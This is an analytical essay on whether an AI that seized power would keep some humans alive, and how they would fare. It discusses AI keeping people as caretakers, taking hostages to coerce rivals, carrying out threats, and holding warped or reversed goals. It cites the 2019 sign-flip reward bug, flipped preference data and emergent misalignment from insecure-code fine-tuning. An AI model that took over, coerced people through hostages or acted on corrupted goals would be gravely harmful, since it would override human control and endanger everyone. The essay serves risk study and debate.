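An AI could have a longer-lasting use for people as insurance. It might keep a small group of caretakers to repair or restart its systems after a disaster. A software fault might stop every copy of the AI at once, or a severe solar storm might destroy its electronics, but people would still be able to make repairs after either. Since the AI could never be quite certain that it had foreseen every way it could fail, it might keep the caretakers for as long as it existed.

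People kept as caretakers might live comfortably. If they were ill, starving or in despair, the AI could not rely on them to restart it after a shutdown, and if it had tormented them, they would have good reason to leave it off. The AI would more likely treat them much like the "pets" in LessWrong's example, keeping them healthy and contented but deciding where they lived, what they learned and whether they had children.

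The AI would need its caretakers to be both obedient and resourceful. People who could improvise in an emergency that no machine had foreseen might also improvise a rebellion or build a rival AI. If the AI bred or trained the independence out of them, they would lose the quality that made them worth keeping. Sealed backup machines of several different designs, placed far apart, could guard against most of the same disasters and would have no desire for freedom. Caretakers would be worth the trouble only if some failure could stop all of these machines but leave humans able to survive and fix it, and it is hard to say what that failure would be.

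### Hostages

An AI could also hold people hostage to put pressure on somebody who cares about them. DiGiovanni notes that an AI may be willing to create suffering on a large scale without wanting it for its own sake, if the suffering helps with its other goals. Threats are the clearest case. When an AI experiments on people or makes them work, their suffering is a side effect that it doesn't need. But a threat works only if the target expects something it badly wants to avoid, so the AI has a reason to make the hostages' prospects as bad as it can, and to look for whatever the target would find hardest to bear.

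An AI could threaten humanity itself during a takeover, as in Christiano's case of a weak AI that carries out its threats. Once the AI had won, such threats would serve no purpose, because the survivors would have nothing left to give it.

The AI would also need a target with both power and sympathy for humans, such as a rival AI with kinder goals or a compassionate alien civilisation. The arguments about sale and acausal trade apply here too, because aliens who would pay to rescue people might also pay to stop somebody from hurting them. An AI that knew this could demand a ransom instead of offering people for sale. One commenter under Matolcsi's essay warned against firm commitments to acausal trade because it is "potentially really scary". Matolcsi agreed that it could be, unless people work out how to handle blackmail.

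Even his own offer comes close to a threat in places. If an AI cared only about its own survival and refused to cooperate at all, he would give it at most a 25 per cent chance of staying switched on. But he insists that he doesn't want to threaten anyone, and an AI that wanted paperclips would lose nothing under his scheme.

The best reason to doubt that an AI would take hostages is that threats often fail. Giving in can invite more threats, so a sensible agent may adopt a policy of never giving in. Soares thinks very capable AIs would do this, and Matolcsi allows that he may be right. If the AI knew that its target would refuse, it would gain nothing from the threat and have no reason to keep hostages.

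The danger is that the AI wrongly expects its target to yield. If the target refuses, the AI can no longer get what it asked for, but it may carry out the threat anyway so that others believe the next one. The hostages would then suffer, possibly for a very long time if that was the threat. An AI might instead bluff with faked evidence and hurt nobody, but this would only work on a target that could not check.

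A threat could involve almost any number of people. One hostage might be enough to sway someone who cared about that person. A target that cared about the total amount of suffering would feel more pressure from a million hostages, and an AI with a single uploaded mind could create that many by copying it.

The table compares the five reasons. Its entries are rough judgements based on the arguments above, since there is nothing to measure.

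| Reason for keeping people | How many | For how long | Likely welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | A few subjects, or whole societies in simulation | Briefly for living people, perhaps much longer for copies | Poor to terrible, as a side effect |
| Sale to aliens | Anything from a few specimens to scans of everyone | Possibly tens of millions of years, mostly in storage | No experience in storage, then whatever the buyer chooses |
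| Payment through acausal trade | Everyone who survives the takeover | A billion years or more on Matolcsi's terms | Good if the payers are kind |
| Labour or insurance | Possibly millions of workers, or a small group of caretakers | Until machines replace the workers; indefinitely for caretakers | Harsh for workers, controlled but tolerable for caretakers |
| Hostages | From one person to vast numbers of copies | As long as the AI wants its threats believed | Terrible on purpose if the AI carries out the threat |

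## Could people be kept because the AI's goals refer to them?

An AI that keeps people as workers or research subjects can do without them once it has something better for the job. It would have a more lasting reason to keep them if its goals were partly about people. The goal might be for humans to exist, to be happy, or to lose, and then a machine couldn't simply replace them. How they fared would depend on exactly what the goal required. Developers now shape an AI's goals only indirectly, through training, so they can't be sure what those goals are.

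### A trace of kindness

Christiano and Soares disagree most about whether a misaligned AI would care about people at all. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that even a very weak preference about humans would decide what happened to them, because sparing humanity would take a tiny share of an AI's resources. He thinks such preferences are likely because "preference formation seems messy". On this view, training leaves a mind with many loosely connected preferences, and some of them could easily concern the civilisation that built it. He says he could be persuaded that the chance of an AI caring a bit is as low as 50 per cent, but not 10 per cent.

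His main evidence is a single case, humans. He estimates that people use well over a millionth of their resources to protect creatures too weak to demand it, although evolution wasn't directed at producing kindness. Companies also push AIs toward kindness by training them on the writing of people who are often kind and rewarding them for seeming kind. Training would put little pressure on AIs to lose a trace of kindness that used almost no resources.

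Soares argues the opposite in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, partly through a story about humans who meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The drones say they would like to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they offer to trade. The humans ask whether all sentient life respects other sentient life. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". Soares hopes for a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in strange ways, but he argues that this hope is a human value, and that an AI will share it only if something in the way it is made instills it.

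Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents that helped to make humans kind, such as their need to trade favours and their use of empathy to understand one another. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano summarises Yudkowsky as concluding that aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being nice and AIs roughly none. Christiano draws nearly the opposite lesson from the list, arguing that if ten unrelated accidents all pushed humans towards kindness, other kinds of mind will probably have had some accidents of their own.

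He finds one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings when humans were not yet very clever, and it has had little time to change them since. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer, so training could remove kindness that served no purpose. Christiano thinks this would happen only if being kind put the AI at a disadvantage during training. Neither man can do much more than guess, because they have only one example of a kind species to reason from.

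### Caring in the wrong way

Soares accepts that people might have a pleasant future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling their wishes in precisely the right way, but he doubts that the AI would do it in the right way. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* develops this doubt by distinguishing two meanings of "caring a little". An AI might hold all human values but give them very little weight, in which case people would get a small but good part of the universe. Or it might hold only a fragment or distorted version of those values, and giving that version more weight would not make it any better.

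Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second possibility with an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It would find the best possible day and make people relive it forever. They don't consider this AI plausible, since engineers who could give it every other human value could probably give it that one too. Their more realistic examples begin with a preference that sounds harmless.

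An AI that wants to preserve humanity might also have preferences about what humans should be like, and so preserve people in a version edited to its own taste. Similarly, people who love nature might still remove child-killing mosquitoes and flesh-eating parasites from it if they could. The edited people might be content, so they need not suffer. But Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, counts it as death if an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of the AI, because the original person is gone.

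Suppose the AI wants "free people getting what they want". If it grants any wish that fits within some budget of matter and energy, humanity lasts only until someone wishes for its destruction. The AI could prevent this by isolating people and granting each person's wishes separately, but the supplement suggests that everyone except the most cautious and thoughtful would then ruin their minds or their lives. If the AI instead gave everyone a small shared world and fulfilled all their desires, those would include spiteful and vengeful ones.

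Other versions go wrong more slowly. The AI might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let those views change but steer every change towards what it prefers. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. The simulated world that falls to its first dictators is another example.

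In several of these cases, the AI doesn't hurt anyone directly. The harm comes from other people or from the victim's own wishes, and the AI doesn't step in because by its own standards nothing has gone wrong. These examples show how survivors could have terrible lives even if the AI isn't cruel and has no use for pain. They also usually involve large populations, since an AI that set out to give people what they want would have little reason to keep only a handful.

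The list shows that there are many ways to care badly, but not that they are likely. Yudkowsky and Soares call the cases examples rather than predictions, and expect that a real AI would never start down this path. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes similarly objected to arguments from the size of the space of possible minds. The commenter argued that most possible minds may be hostile to humans, but developers don't pick one at random. They are trying to build one that resembles a human mind in many respects.

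Christiano also thinks the target only seems narrow. A normal person trying to help a group of creatures tries something else if the creatures object. He imagines a weak alien species waiting for humans to arrive. One alien hopes that the humans, who care a tiny bit about being nice, will leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will impose some transformation as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first alien better understands how caring works, because respecting others usually includes respecting their independence.

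Soares replied that he worries less about help that people reject at once than about a long series of changes. Because people's preferences aren't very consistent, they might agree to each step and still reach an outcome they would have refused at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies who suddenly gain the power to commit themselves permanently. Another commenter asked why a helper with such worries wouldn't just leave the creatures alone. That is a good answer if the AI cares about what people themselves would count as help, but it doesn't protect people from an AI that has its own idea of what humans should become.

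The exchange with Christiano made Soares slightly more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans but warp them in a direction it preferred. He said the argument supported a chance of at least one in 1,000, though he still expected that people would most likely just be dead.

### Puppets and plush toys

A goal about people may not require any real people. In another story from *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an AI burns everyone on Earth for fuel and then fills galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches. The puppets are vaguely human-shaped and have no inner life. They perform exaggerated dances, and no two of them ever say the same thing. The shows satisfy drives that the AI picked up in training, when it was surrounded by human behaviour.

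A commenter under Greenblatt's notes thought that something fake can satisfy many human desires. Someone who wants a pet can sometimes make do with a plush toy, and an AI that wants humans might likewise make do with an imitation. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he doesn't count a world full of optimised copies as humanity surviving.

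If the imitations feel nothing, this outcome amounts to extinction. For the AI to keep survivors of the takeover, its goal must be about those particular people, or about something that only real people can supply. Greenblatt thinks training could produce a goal of the first kind, because people are so prominent in everything an AI learns from. He expects most AIs would drop it after reflecting on what they wanted, and would settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans alive now.

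### What a weak preference can buy

Even an AI that did care about real people might do nothing for them, as the critic who gave the example of the peaches and apples pointed out. Greenblatt, by contrast, has in mind an AI that sets aside a share of its resources for humans. To express the disagreement in algebra, suppose an AI divides its total resources *R* between its main project, which gets *x*, and humans, who get *y*, and let *w* be a very small number, such as a billionth.

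If an AI divides its resources *R* between its own project (*x*) and humans (*y*), its choice depends on how it values the outcome as well as on the weight *w* it gives humans, here one billionth. If it values the outcome at *x* + *wy*, moving a unit from its project to humans loses one point and gains a billionth of a point, so the best choice is *y* = 0 and humans go extinct. If it values the outcome at (1 − *w*) log *x* + *w* log *y*, each further unit given to either use adds less than the one before. The best choice is then *y* = *wR*, which gives humans a billionth of the AI's resources, enough to survive comfortably.

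Greenblatt says he isn't assuming diminishing returns like those in the second rule. He defines caring slightly as caring enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He also points to human motives that aren't about trading resources for outcomes. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, because they care about what they do to others as well as how matter ends up arranged.

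The critic thought this was a fair description of humans and parliaments but a poor fit for AIs trained by reward. He also suggested why friendly answers from today's models may be misleading. A model that chooses at random, but favors options it values more, has some chance of saying yes when asked once whether to preserve Earth. If preserving Earth takes many steps and the model can choose differently at each one, that chance shrinks quickly. With a one in ten chance of choosing Earth at each of five steps, it would complete the plan once in 100,000 attempts.

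Other commenters under Greenblatt's notes objected to the idea of a fixed share. One argued that an AI might want to give a small share to an enormous number of things, with humanity only one of them. Another calculated how much computing a person would displace. If advanced computers can perform 10³⁵ operations a second per kilogram, and a minimally comfortable human needs 100 times their own weight in supplies, then one second of one person's life takes up matter that could perform about 10³⁹ operations. The commenter equated that to about three billion years of work for all the computers that exist today. The figure would matter to an AI that followed the first rule but not to one that followed the second.

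Greenblatt has become somewhat less hopeful that the AI's own goals would lead it to keep people alive. In the discussion, he guessed there was about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. He guessed there was about a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them a reason to spend that much, provided that they cared about such trade and nobody outbid those who wanted humans to survive.

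### A trace of cruelty

The argument from messy training isn't specific to kindness. In the thread under Soares's post, a commenter asked Christiano why a misaligned AI that could devote a trillionth of its resources to protecting weak creatures couldn't devote another trillionth to other human-like wants, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising arbitrary power over others. The commenter thought that, selfishly, they might rather be killed than face whatever the AI's combined desires led it to do with humanity.

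Christiano didn't dispute this, and replied that an AI might well care about what happens to humans in a way that conflicts with what they want. He had set aside spite from the start and was arguing only against the claim that AIs would be too indifferent to do anything except use people for their atoms. He had originally said that an AI might care a little "one way or the other".

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in a footnote to their supplement. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from every concept it came across. If it did, they write, it would need a bias towards the things humans speak well of, or it "would care about Hell about as much as it cared about Heaven". Developers try to create such a bias by rewarding kind behaviour and discouraging cruelty. This gives some reason to expect more traces of kindness than of cruelty, but no one has measured either in the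 case that matters, after an AI has become vastly more capable and thought about what it wants.

An AI's kind and cruel desires wouldn't necessarily cancel out. Each would take so few resources to satisfy that the AI could act on both. For example, it might give most survivors a pleasant life and torment others.

### Near misses

An AI could cause a terrible outcome without being cruel if its goals came close to human values but were wrong in some final detail. This is called a near miss because the attempt to give the AI human values almost succeeded, not because harm was narrowly avoided.

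The simplest example is a reversed sign. Suppose somebody managed to write down everything humans value as a mathematical function *V*, which increases as the world gets better, and told a superintelligence to maximise it. Then a programming mistake, or a cosmic ray that changes one digit in the computer's memory, turns *V* into −*V*. The AI now makes the world as bad as it can by human standards. If those standards rank endless torment below death, it will keep its victims alive. An AI told to make paperclips would have no such reason to keep people alive, because it would need only their atoms.

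The more accurately *V* captures what people dread, the more accurately the AI can produce it, so better original work leads to greater harm. Similarly, a nearly correct message can do more damage than gibberish. During the 2016 presidential campaign, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, asked the IT staff whether an email warning him to change his password was genuine. A staff member replied that it was "legitimate", which helped hackers get into Podesta's account. The staff member later said that he had meant to type "illegitimate".

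In a less extreme near miss, people might ask an AI to fill space with happy minds, and the AI might have a slightly wrong idea of how a happy mind works. It could then create vast numbers of people with severe depression or anxiety and count each of them as a success. Each person would probably suffer much less than under a reversed sign, because the AI wouldn't be looking for the worst experience possible. But an AI with unrelated goals might never have made these minds.

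Human kindness can misfire in this way too. In some Buddhist traditions, people release captive animals as an act of mercy. In some places this has become a business, and hunters trap birds only because customers will pay to free them. The hunters then wait nearby to trap the birds again.

An AI with nearly human values isn't necessarily worse than one with very different values. An AI that had absorbed most of human morality might at least avoid causing the most extreme agony, while one that wanted paperclips would have no objection to simulating people in unbearable pain if the simulations taught it something useful. The reversed sign is also a toy example, because it assumes that human values fit into one formula, that the AI's goal sits in one place where a single error can reverse it, and that no one checks. Error-correcting memory protects against errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent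 teams could compare their versions of the goal. Some danger remains, and whether it makes partial success at alignment risky is a question about priorities.

### The reversed sign of 2019

A reversed sign has spoiled the training of a language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described training a model at OpenAI to write in a chosen style. They used a version of GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's chatbots, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). For one task, the model read a short extract from a book and continued it for 24 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People saw four continuations and picked the one with the most positive sentiment. The team used these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which text people would like. They then adjusted the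 first model to produce text that the reward model scored highly.

A model that chases a high score can drift into nonsense that happens to please the reward model. To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the text that the original model would have written. Training therefore maximised

*r* − *βD*

where *r* is the predicted human approval, *D* measures the drift away from natural text, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The method worked well. With 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original 88 per cent of the time on the sentiment task.

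Then somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, according to Ziegler and colleagues, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training maximised −*r* − *βD*. Training therefore favoured text that people would rate badly but that was still natural English. The team had told the human raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit passages, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to stop the production line.

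They called the result "maximally bad output", and it has the structure of a near miss. The raters followed instructions written to keep bad text out, so the reward model learned from their ratings what to mark down. The penalty that protected fluency kept the output from collapsing into harmless noise. But the model only wrote passages of a couple of dozen tokens and made no plans involving people, and anyone who read a single line could see that it had failed. A superintelligence with reversed goals would be dangerous only if the reversal stayed hidden until it was too late to stop the AI, and the incident gives no reason to think the reversal would stay hidden that long.

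An error that affects only some of the training data would be harder to notice. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call flipped preferences "ubiquitous" in the human feedback that developers collect, meaning that the record often shows people preferring the answer they actually liked less. Suppose that a rater truly prefers answer A to answer B with probability *p*, and that the record flips with probability *ε*. The data will then show a preference for A with probability

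(1 − *ε*)*p* + *ε*(1 − *p*).

Flips weaken the signal if *ε* is below one half and reverse it if *ε* is above one half. A large dataset is very unlikely to be mostly backwards. However, Xu and colleagues let the chance of a flip vary between pairs of answers, since some comparisons are more confusing than others. They propose a training method that estimates this chance and corrects for it. If flips were concentrated on one kind of question, a model could learn the opposite of what people wanted on that subject and behave well on all the others. That would look more like a near miss than the 2019 bug did, though the harm in current systems is bad answers.

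### Hostile answers from insecure code

A later experiment produced hostility towards humans without any reversed sign. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained language models on examples of insecure code, which has flaws that an attacker could exploit. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or the future of humanity. Yet when the researchers asked the models about topics unrelated to code, some answers were hostile, including the claim that AI should enslave humans.

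Enslavement would be a preservation outcome, but that answer is poor evidence that a misaligned AI would want it. Stories about machines that enslave people are common in the writing that language models learn from, and a model that has begun to answer like a villain could be drawing on them. The experiment tested what the models would write when asked, not whether they would pursue the same aim across different situations or keep it while becoming more capable.

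The finding matters more for what it suggests about training, since a narrow change had wide effects that nobody had asked for. This fits Christiano's description of preference formation as messy. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked inside the models for the cause and concluded that training on insecure code weakens the internal structures that keep a model aligned, even though the code concerns an unrelated field. On that account, the hostile answers come from a loss of restraint, and the models needn't have acquired any new goal about humans. For an AI's goals to require keeping people in misery, it would have to acquire such a goal and retain it through everything it later learned.

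## Could a single person be the only survivor?

The usual picture of an AI with one human victim comes from Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a military supercomputer for a third world war. The American machine becomes conscious, absorbs the other two, calls itself AM and kills almost everyone. It hates humanity for making it immensely powerful but unable to move freely or create anything, so it keeps five people alive underground and tortures them for more than a century. AM can prolong their lives indefinitely and prevents them from killing themselves, but it can't stop them from killing each other. Ellen and the narrator, Ted, kill the other three out of mercy, and then Ted kills Ellen. AM can't revive the dead, so it turns Ted into a soft, slow creature that can't harm itself, and distorts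 his sense of time.

In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the AI, AM, wants five victims and ends up with one only because the others are killed to end their suffering. If AM had scanned their brains, it could have brought them all back, and Ted's mercy killings would have achieved nothing. The story offers no evidence about what a real AI would do.

### Turchin's six routes

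In October 2025 Turchin, who wrote the open letter to misaligned AIs, described a similar fear in a short forum post about a "lonely survivor". In his version, the AI kills everyone "except me", and he lists six ways this could happen. The table's last column applies the definition of a preservation outcome, which Turchin does not use.

| Route | What happens to the survivor | Does the AI keep them on purpose? |
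|---|---|---|
| Chance | The AI stops working or fails to kill them, and they live on in the ruins | No |
| Hostage | The AI keeps them for experiments or for a future bargain with aliens | Yes |
| Torture | The AI torments them and many others because its goals went wrong | Yes |
| Rescue | Aliens save them, a friendly AI elsewhere recreates them, or they wake from a simulation or a dream | No |
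| Merger | They become part of the AI, perhaps as an upload | Possibly |
| Failing simulation | They already live in a hostile AI's simulation, which it can't switch off completely | No |

The clearest cases of an AI keeping people alive are those in which it holds them hostage or tortures them. Turchin expects either case to involve more than one person, and he notes that a hostage's life could be good.

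His argument combines the physical claim that an AI takeover could leave one person alive with an idea called quantum immortality. According to this idea, if some version of a person survives every danger, that person should expect to be among the survivors, however few there are. This makes a remote possibility seem inevitable for the individual.

### Quantum immortality

Quantum immortality usually starts from the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Suppose a machine measures a particle while Ana is asleep, and kills her instantly if the result is "down". If there is only one world, she has a 50 per cent chance of waking up, but under many-worlds she lives in one branch and dies in another. A dead person experiences nothing, so Ana can only ever observe that she wakes up. However often the machine repeats the measurement, she is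 still alive in some branch.

Hugh Everett, who proposed many-worlds in 1957, apparently believed in this kind of immortality but never said so in public. The physicist Max Tegmark made the thought experiment widely known. In *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Tegmark (1997) said it was the only test he could think of that might distinguish many-worlds from the older Copenhagen interpretation. His version requires death to come faster than a person can perceive.

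None of this is a reason for anyone to harm themselves. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) defends quantum immortality but considers it one of the strongest arguments against suicide, and he urges anyone with suicidal thoughts to seek professional help.

According to Turchin, the idea rests on two assumptions. First, for every situation that kills Ana, an exact copy of her must survive it somewhere. The many-worlds interpretation would provide such copies, as would an ordinary universe large and varied enough for the same arrangements of matter to recur. Second, the survival of a copy must count as Ana's own survival. If personal identity requires an unbroken chain of cause and effect, her continuation in another branch counts, but an exact copy in a distant region of space does not.

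Turchin compares three theories of identity with three theories about the size of reality and finds that some form of immortality follows in six of the nine combinations. He then assigns it a credence of 50 per cent as an example, though he admits such numbers are arbitrary. Counting combinations is a poor guide to probability because it treats them all as equally likely. Three of the six also depend on the view that all conscious beings are the same person.

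Turchin connects this to AI by asking how anyone could stay alive for an extremely long time. Once the ordinary ways of surviving run out, most of those left are strange. A world in which an AI tortures people for ever may be very improbable, but he thinks it could be one of the likelier ways to live almost for ever in human form. Quantum immortality would make such worlds a larger part of what a person should expect to experience, without making them more common. Turchin also thinks there are happier ways to survive, through better medicine and perhaps the revival of frozen bodies, which make endless suffering less likely for people alive today.

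### Before and after a catastrophe begins

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome in which everyone lives, and a 10 per cent chance that an AI keeps 1,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people. These numbers are invented for the sake of the arithmetic, and they are not estimates of the real risk. If Ana is as likely as anyone else to be kept, the probability that she ends up in the group of 1,000 is

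0.1 × 1,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

If she is alive afterwards, she is either in that group or in the good outcome. So, given that she is alive, the probability that the AI is keeping her is

1.2 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.4 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 3 in 100 million. If the AI kept one person instead of 1,000, it would be 3 in 100 billion. Ana's survival would almost certainly mean that things had gone well. Even if she were sure to survive in some branch, nearly all of the living Anas would be in the good outcome.

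Suppose the catastrophe has begun and Ana can see people dying, so the good outcome is no longer possible. She has about 2 chances in 100 million of being kept by the AI, and otherwise she will die. If she is alive at the end, she must be one of the 1,000 it kept. On an ordinary view of probability, this gives her little reason to expect captivity, because she will almost certainly be dead. But if quantum immortality guarantees that she survives somewhere, she should expect to be a captive.

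Turchin accepts that his argument applies only once the catastrophe has visibly begun. Before then, he thinks he is more likely to survive in a world where AI is aligned or was never built.

Quantum immortality might lead Ana to expect to survive, but even at this stage it gives her little reason to expect to be the only survivor. The larger the group of survivors, the more likely she is to belong to it. If the AI were equally likely to keep half of humanity or a single person, someone who survived would be about four billion times as likely to be in the large group. Turchin guesses that he would see around half of all people survive at first, though he thinks their number might then fall quickly.

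### What would have saved the survivor?

Turchin and Miller (2025) ask how people who expect AI to kill everyone, but who also believe in quantum immortality, should expect to survive. They might survive because they were wrong about the danger or because they were extremely lucky. James Miller, an economist, devised a puzzle that shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The forum version of the paper, Miller and Turchin's *Quantum Immortality*, describes the puzzle in full.

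Suppose Ana doesn't know the tenth digit of π and makes a guess before she goes to sleep. Seven coins are then flipped, and quantum chance decides how they land. She wakes up only if she guessed correctly or all seven coins came up heads. Her guess has a one in ten chance of being right, and the chance of seven heads is one in 128. If she wakes up, ordinary reasoning gives the probability that her guess was right as

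0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 0.93.

But if Ana is certain in advance that she will wake up, it seems she should already be 93 per cent sure of her guess. That is absurd, because she knows nothing about the digit and can't learn anything by going to sleep.

Ana could also reason forwards from the moment of her guess. There is a 90 per cent chance that she guessed the wrong digit, in which case she will survive in a branch where all the coins landed heads. On this reasoning, she should expect the coins to save her. Miller and Turchin trace the disagreement to two views of identity. On a state-based view, Ana could turn out to be any surviving mind that matches hers, while on a path-based view she is the continuation of one particular history, and what matters is where that history leads.

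The chance of being a lone survivor depends heavily on which view of identity is correct. Suppose the nature of AI has already settled whether it will be safe or take over, just as mathematics has settled the digits of π, and Ana assigns these outcomes the same probabilities as before, 40 and 60 per cent. On the state-based view, the chance that she finds herself a captive stays at about 3 in 100 million. On the path-based view, she has a 60 per cent chance of being on a path that leads to a takeover. If quantum immortality is true, she survives on that path, so she should think it more likely than not that she will live through the catastrophe. Miller and Turchin don't give these figures, but they follow from the two views. The answers differ by a factor of about 20 million, and no observation can show which view is correct.

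Miller and Turchin see three ways out of the puzzle. Ana could stop trying to estimate what will save her, or accept that she can predict a digit of π by going to sleep. They take the third more seriously, which is that whatever will save her may already be visible in the present. For example, growing tension over Taiwan might be a sign that a war will cut off the supply of computer chips and slow AI down. They concede that they haven't proved such an effect exists. A commenter replied that nothing so strange is needed, because believing in quantum immortality is like hearing from a reliable genie that you will live forever, and you can update on that news in the usual way.

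### Do the lost branches count?

The main objection to quantum immortality is that the branches in which Ana survives have less and less weight. In many-worlds, each branch has a weight that determines how much it counts. This weight is given by the Born rule, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of measurement outcomes. After one even chance of death, the branches in which Ana survives together have half the original weight, and after ten they have less than a thousandth.

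Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, argues that this loss is what matters. He imagines one vast universe where many planets each have a copy of the same person. If half of the copies die, the survivors gain nothing, since "consciousness can not magically jump into them from the dead copies". If the victims took several minutes to die, everybody would agree that something terrible had happened to them, and a faster death leaves the survivors no better off. In the example above, once the catastrophe has begun, the captive Anas have about 2 parts in 100 million of the weight Ana has now. On Mallah's view, she should fear death far more than captivity.

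Turchin replies that it depends on what a person values. If a mother stakes her life on a lottery to pay for her child's treatment, in most worlds the child ends up with neither the treatment nor a mother. Someone who cares only about their own experiences could ignore the worlds in which they have none. Turchin also suggests that dying minds lose memories until they become identical to other simplified minds, and that their combined weight makes up for the loss. By his calculation, forgetting a single kilobit could multiply a person's weight by 10³⁰⁰. That would make forgetting enormously valuable, which Turchin himself calls absurd for a human being.

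Among those who accept many-worlds, Tegmark thinks people should expect to survive such experiments, while the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace disagree. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien, 2025) reviews the dispute. Carroll points out that many people dread sudden oblivion for its own sake, and that the branches where it happens are as real as the others. Papineau argues that believers wrongly project the certainty a survivor has after the event back to before it.

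O'Brien thinks the two sides are answering different questions. One side asks what will happen, and the Born rule gives the right answer to that. The other asks what Ana's living successors will experience, given that she has some. O'Brien argues that many-worlds doesn't determine which question should guide her decisions about her own future. If so, accepting quantum immortality is partly a choice about what to care about, and a person who also cares about the empty branches has no reason to plan mainly for captivity.

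O'Brien's defence also fits an AI takeover poorly. He restricts it to deaths that come without any warning, such as the sudden collapse of empty space into a lower energy state, which would destroy everything at the speed of light. Turchin's argument starts only after the victim has seen the catastrophe begin. By then, the AI may already have chosen whom to keep, and Ana may not know whether she was chosen. If so, she has only the ordinary chance of survival, which is very low. O'Brien considers a similar case, in which someone may or may not have already received a fatal dose of radiation. He calls it a powerful objection to any guarantee of survival, although he questions whether there is always a definite interval between the branching and the discovery.

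Many-worlds may also be wrong. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that it cannot account for the Born rule and so cannot explain the probabilities that physicists measure. If they are right, quantum immortality would have to rely on a vast universe containing distant copies of Ana that have no connection with her.

### What a survivor could infer

Mallah explains why a captive who outlived almost everyone else usually couldn't treat this as proof of quantum immortality. If 200 people out of ten billion each face an even chance of death, about 100 of them will survive whether there is one world or many, so their survival isn't evidence for either. The same applies if an AI deliberately keeps 1,000 people alive, because those 1,000 would find themselves alive even if there were only one world.

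Turchin objects that a long enough run of luck would be different. If 200 people each faced twenty such chances in a row and there were only one world, probably no one would survive, so anyone still alive would have some reason to suspect that there is more than one. But this objection doesn't apply to someone an AI chose to spare, because that person didn't survive through a long run of luck.

Papineau would say that even the survivor gains no evidence for many-worlds, because many-worlds guarantees that somebody survives but doesn't make it any more likely that this particular person does. O'Brien replies that the same reasoning would rule out a popular explanation of why the laws of physics suit life, which is that there are many universes with different laws and people can only find themselves in one that supports life.

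### Why an AI would keep exactly one person

Without quantum immortality, would an AI have any reason to keep just one person alive? The answer below is inferred from the possible motives for keeping people, not taken from any source.

Most of those motives favour a larger group. A researcher learns little from a single subject, because there is nobody to compare them with. A lone caretaker might fall ill just when the AI needs repairs. A kind AI would have no reason to keep only one person, and an AI that enjoyed one person's misery would probably enjoy a second person's too. One hostage might be enough, but only if whoever the AI was trying to coerce cared about that person in particular.

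The clearest exception is a goal that refers to one person. Suppose developers trained an AI to obey the founder of their company, protect a president or win a particular user's approval, and the AI took over with a distorted version of that goal. It could treat everyone else as an obstacle or raw material, but it could not replace the person its goal was about. An AI that wanted to protect the president might keep them sedated in a vault for centuries. One that wanted the user's approval might alter the user's brain until they approved of everything.

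There are two reasons to doubt that an AI would keep only its user alive. Developers usually train an AI to help whoever is using it, so a lasting attachment to one person would be an unusual result. And an AI that cared only about the record of its user's approval could write that record itself and would not need the user.

A rule that sets a minimum could also lead to a single survivor. For example, an AI that must never let humanity die out could comply by keeping one person alive, however miserable. But the AI would break its rule if that person died, so keeping several would be safer.

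A much more ordinary possibility is that one person is left by accident. If a few people hid from the AI and died one after another without having children, one of them would be the last. That person might be alone for an hour or for decades, but the AI wouldn't be keeping them alive, so their suffering would last no longer than a natural lifespan.

If an AI kept one person alive on purpose, it would probably choose a particular person rather than a random member of the public. If its goal were about its company's founder, for instance, the founder would bear nearly all of the risk, whereas in the example of the 1,000 captives everyone has the same tiny chance of being chosen.

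## How likely is it that a few people survive and suffer?

Nobody seems to have published a probability that an AI will take over, keep a few people alive and make their lives worse than death. Existing estimates cover only parts of this outcome, mostly whether AI will take over and how many people would die if it did. These estimates are personal guesses, and the people who made them often warn against relying on them.

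### How many people would a takeover kill?

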